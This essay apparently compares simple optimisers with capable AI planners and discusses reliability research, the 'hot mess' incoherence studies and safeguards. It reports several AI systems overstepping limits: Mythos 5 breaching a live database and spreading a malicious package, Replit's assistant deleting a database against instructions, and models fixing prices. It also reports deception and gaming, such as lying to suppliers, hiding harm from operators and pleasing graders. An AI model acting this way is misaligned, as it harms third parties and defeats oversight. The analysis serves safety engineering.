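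| Does the failure recur under the same conditions? | Nearly always. MCAS acted again five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming. | Sometimes. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of simulated runs. |
| Does a patch hold? | Usually, against the same fault. MCAS now acts only once on a false reading. | Less reliably. By September 2026 price-fixing had stopped in the vending test, but lying to suppliers had not. |
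| How does the system respond to correction? | It obeys an off switch and works against anything less. MCAS undid the pilots' trimming until they cut the power. | It depends on timing. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. |
| How far can the harm spread? | Along physical or market connections. In Spain, each trip raised the voltage for the plants still running. | Wherever its access reaches. Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package. |

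### Foresight, skill and authority

A simple optimiser that causes an unforeseen harm needs both new information and a new rule. Even an accurate count of the remaining buyers would not have slowed the 2010 program, because its rule did not use that number. Fable 5 already had the information it needed, so only its objective had to change. Few cases are this clear. Mythos 5, for example, explained away the evidence of harm.

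A better sensor and better-chosen constants usually make a controller safer, but its danger depends more on how much it can change without permission.

The effect of skill is harder to isolate in planners. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger networks often produced worse results when given the same flawed target. Some newer commercial models have behaved better than older ones, but their developers changed the training as well as the capability. Progress has also been uneven. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

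If a controller fails under certain conditions, engineers can recreate those conditions, fix the fault and check the fix. The hard part is finding the conditions. A planner may behave well in a hundred identical runs and badly in the next. If each run has a 1% chance of failure, testers have a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs, and they need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

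In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that US aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. They tested 15 AI models on twelve measures of reliability. One measure scores consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. MCAS with a stuck vane would therefore have scored as perfectly consistent. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy improved much more.

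Patches are easier to check when a failure repeats exactly, but a planner that loses one shortcut can look for the next best one. The vending tests support this only weakly, since nobody has shown that a particular patch ended the price-fixing.

A simple optimiser cannot resist being switched off. A planner might predict that someone will switch it off and treat this as an obstacle, but the documented cases are less extreme. Mythos 5 seems to have strayed beyond its instructions rather than deliberately resisted them. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

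The worst documented harms, including the 737 MAX crashes and the Iberian blackout, have come from simple optimisers. This may only be because people have so far given simple optimisers more authority than they have given capable planners.

### The 2010 order in the hands of a planner

Suppose a fund gives a planner with an accurate market model the 2010 order to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion. The order arrives on a morning when traders are nervous, and the planner considers selling at a steady rate over *T* hours.

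- Selling lowers the price the fund receives, which costs it 40/*T* million dollars.
- Waiting leaves the fund's portfolio uninsured for longer, a risk worth 10*T* million dollars.
- Other people lose 120/*T* million dollars, for example when stop-loss orders sell their shares just before the price recovers.

These formulas are invented, but the first gives a cost of $120 million for a 20-minute sale, which is within Menkveld and Yueshen's estimate of Waddell & Reed's loss.

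| Length of sale | Price impact on the fund | Cost of waiting | Losses to others | Fund's total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $120m | $3m | $360m | $123m | $483m |
| 2 hours | $20m | $20m | $60m | $40m | $100m |
| 4 hours | $10m | $40m | $30m | $50m | $80m |

The planner's only goal is to sell every contract. All of these schedules do that, so it ranks them equally, even though it predicts that a 20-minute sale would cost other people $360 million.

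A capable planner can still adjust its trading to what it predicts, which the 2010 program could not do. If it predicts that a very fast sale would run out of buyers, it slows down, which happens to benefit other traders. If it predicts that the fund's staff will cancel the order when prices fall, it may sell faster to finish before they do. It could even post large buy orders that it intends to cancel, making demand look strong to attract real buyers. This would be spoofing, like Navinder Sarao's but in the opposite direction.

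If trading cost is added to the goal, the planner chooses a two-hour sale because the fund's total is lowest there. Compared with a 20-minute sale, this cuts other people's losses from $360 million to $60 million as a by-product. The planner needs the new objective to have a reason to slow down, and it needs the market model to work out by how much before any price has fallen. A program with the same objective but no forecasts could only react, perhaps by pausing after a 2% fall.

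Finally, add harm to others with a weight *w*. The planner now minimises 40/*T* + 120*w*/*T* + 10*T*, which is lowest at

*T* = 2√(1 + 3*w*)

With *w* = 1, the planner counts a dollar lost by someone else the same as a dollar lost by the fund, and it takes four hours. With *w* = 0.1, it takes about 2 hours 17 minutes, not much longer than if it ignored other people's losses. Its forecasts are identical in both cases, so the difference in time comes entirely from the objective.

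The new term also discourages fake buy orders if it covers the losses of the buyers they mislead. But if it covers only losses in E-minis, the planner can sell SPY or individual shares instead and shift the losses to people the term leaves out.

Even a perfect seller might not have prevented the real crash. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, from the derivatives trade publication FOW, reports that long-term sellers as a group had sold a net 80,000 contracts by 2:45, about 13 times the usual number. The program had sold only about 35,000 of these. Waddell & Reed denied disrupting the market. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. That may be true on most days, but an accurate market model would have to account for the days when it is not.

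### One specification problem

Some people would see all these failures as one problem, in which somebody gave a system a target that left out something important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof supports this view, since it requires only that a system keeps improving an incomplete proxy, by whatever method. The networks that blocked the slip road also showed that there is no sharp break between simple optimisers and capable planners. In the last step of the thought experiment, the harm falls because the objective has changed, while the planner's knowledge stays the same.

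This view is appealing in practice because it suggests that lessons from simple optimisers carry over to capable planners. Spain is making solar plants more useful by giving them a better target, and a company might do the same with a language model that runs a shop.

But the target alone does not explain how planners behave, since Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed different rates of cartel behaviour. Omissions in an order are also more harmful when the system can plan ahead. An order can safely leave out any mention of honesty if the program carrying it out can only sell 9% of volume, but not if it goes to a planner that could invent buyers.

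### Catastrophe as a product of competence

A second view is that the simple cases are misleading because a system must be competent to cause a catastrophe, as Marklund and colleagues' theory implies under its assumptions. Someone who studied only autopilots and tap changers might expect failures to appear early, repeat exactly and stay fixed after a patch. But a planner could behave well in every test until it became skilled enough to find a much more rewarding shortcut. The slip-road experiment is a small-scale example.

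MCAS was not very competent, but even a simple rule can kill hundreds of people if engineers let it control an airliner's tail. A disaster of that size therefore does not require competence. Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with far larger disasters, which a system as simple as a thermostat could not cause.

Distinguishing the authority people give a system from the authority it can obtain for itself helps reconcile the two views. A simple optimiser has only the first kind. Mythos 5 obtained some of the second when it broke into a security company's live database. If planners become better at this, it will be harder to judge how much harm they can do from the authority people gave them.

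### Failures that look like accidents

A third position is that capable systems will mostly fail by acting inconsistently rather than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) calls this the "hot mess" theory. He had five researchers rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six rank them by coherence, meaning how well a single goal explains their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein describes the survey as a pilot.

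Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinion with measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average result over repeated runs and its target, such as a plant's set-point. Variance is the average squared distance of the model's results from their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

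| Model | Results | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 105, 115, 105, 115 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 0.2 |

Model A consistently aims at the wrong value. Model B is right on average but never right in any single run.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all of which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.

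#### Longer reasoning and larger models

In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. Instructing the models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

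On general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The errors they still made were less incoherent on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

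Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. On their blog, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

The comparison with industrial accidents is poorly chosen because, by the paper's own measure, many real accidents with controllers come from bias, as with MCAS and Spain's fixed power factors. Distracted operators do contribute to accidents, but the machine often behaves consistently.

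#### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, objects that a ratio does not measure the amount of harm. If a model's squared bias falls from 60 to 1 and its variance from 40 to 9, both kinds of error shrink, but incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 40% to 90%.

When the outcome is yes or no, a model can appear more incoherent simply because it does harm less often. If a harmful run scores 1 and a harmless run scores 0, a model that does harm in a share *p* of runs has a total error of *p*, a squared bias of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Its error-incoherence, which is variance divided by total error, is therefore 1 − *p*. Mythos 5, which does harm in about 80% of runs, would score 0.2, while Claude Opus 5, which does harm in roughly 30%, would score 0.7.

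The same post says that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions. The post also argues that the bias of the smallest networks came from inability and is not evidence of wrong goals. A member of the research team replied that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, which was closer to how consistent errors were across repeated attempts. The team later revised its blog post. The finding about longer reasoning is more secure, and the critic does not dispute it.

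Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines different causes of failure: a model may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values. The post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision. If this corrects the behaviour, the model had lost track. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident came close to this test. The late reminder worked, which suggests that lost context caused some of that failure.

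Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limitation of their work for narrow objectives. Their tasks had well-defined targets, such as a correct answer or a passing software test, and they believe these targets contained little error. They divide bias into a model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. More capable models should reduce the first kind of bias, along with variance, but the second kind would remain, and Hägele and colleagues worry that it would come to dominate. Their results are therefore compatible with serious harm from incomplete targets, and they recommend relatively more research on reward hacking.

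Incoherence also doesn't necessarily make a system weak. Sohl-Dickstein suggests thinking of effectiveness as a system's capability multiplied by the share of it that the system applies coherently. By this measure, a system with a capability of 100 that applies 50% of it coherently scores 50, which is higher than the 9 scored by a system with a capability of 10 that applies 90% coherently.

### The case for ordinary safety engineering

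Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think familiar engineering methods can handle most of these failures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, along with circuit breakers and duplicates of critical components. They also recommend "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives each system only the access its task requires. They cite nuclear reactors, where narrow automatic tools do the fast work and people control the whole plant.

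Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the risk is zero, and that research could help settle the question. Their main argument is that organisations test systems on less important work before trusting them with more. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them from the shop, its owner would switch it off long before putting it in charge of anything critical.

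Testing should catch common, obvious failures, but it is less reassuring about failures under conditions that never arose in the tests. Crews had coped with false altimeter readings before flight 1951 crashed. A planner that behaves differently when it recognises a test would be harder still to screen. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings.

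*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that the essay it replies to has significant flaws and is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if this is true, it does not make the essay's engineering advice wrong. Properly enforced least privilege would have kept the 2026 security tests away from outside systems, whatever one believes about superintelligence.

### Matching safeguards to failures

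Hard limits suit simple optimisers best, because engineers often know which quantity to limit. Boeing's limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser works even when the sensor is wrong. The 2010 trading pause also left the selling program's target unchanged. FOW reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, but prices had already begun to recover.

For a planner, limits on access are more useful than bans on particular actions. A ban on forming cartels might not have stopped Fable 5, which called its plan "market stabilization". Blocking its contact with competitors would have made price-fixing much harder under any name.

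A penalty for side effects suits a planner that already predicts them. A simple optimiser can use such a penalty only for effects it measures, such as the price in a selling program. Somebody has to choose the penalty's weight, and the thought experiment shows that a small weight may achieve little. A penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour, like Laidlaw and colleagues', covers some effects that nobody listed, but it may also prevent useful new behaviour.

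Neither safeguard is enough when many controllers interact, as they did in Spain. Such controllers also need coordination, such as central set-points, staggered limits or rules that regulators test on the whole network. With AI planners, it matters who does the coordinating, because a group of sellers may coordinate at the expense of people outside the group, to whom a grid operator or regulator has responsibilities. The models in the July 2026 vending test agreed on minimum prices when they could email one another.

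Human approval works for decisions that are few, slow and hard to reverse. It would have been too slow for the final seconds of the Iberian cascade. A selling program that acts once a second would need 1,200 approvals in 20 minutes, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who has to approve everything ends up approving without checking. At Citigroup, a trader overrode hundreds of warnings on a single order. It would be more sensible to ask someone to choose between a 20-minute sale and a four-hour one, and to show them the predicted losses to others. That person would also need information from a source other than the planner, since Mythos 5 disclosed possible harm less often when it expected operators to read its answer.

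A company can reduce inconsistent failures by running several copies of a model and combining their answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In practice, the copies' plans would have to agree before the company acted, because many real actions can't be undone.

Suppose three copies of a planner vote on a plan and make mistakes independently. If each has a 30% chance of choosing a harmful plan, the majority chooses one about 22% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, the majority does so about 90% of the time, so voting makes a consistent failure more common.
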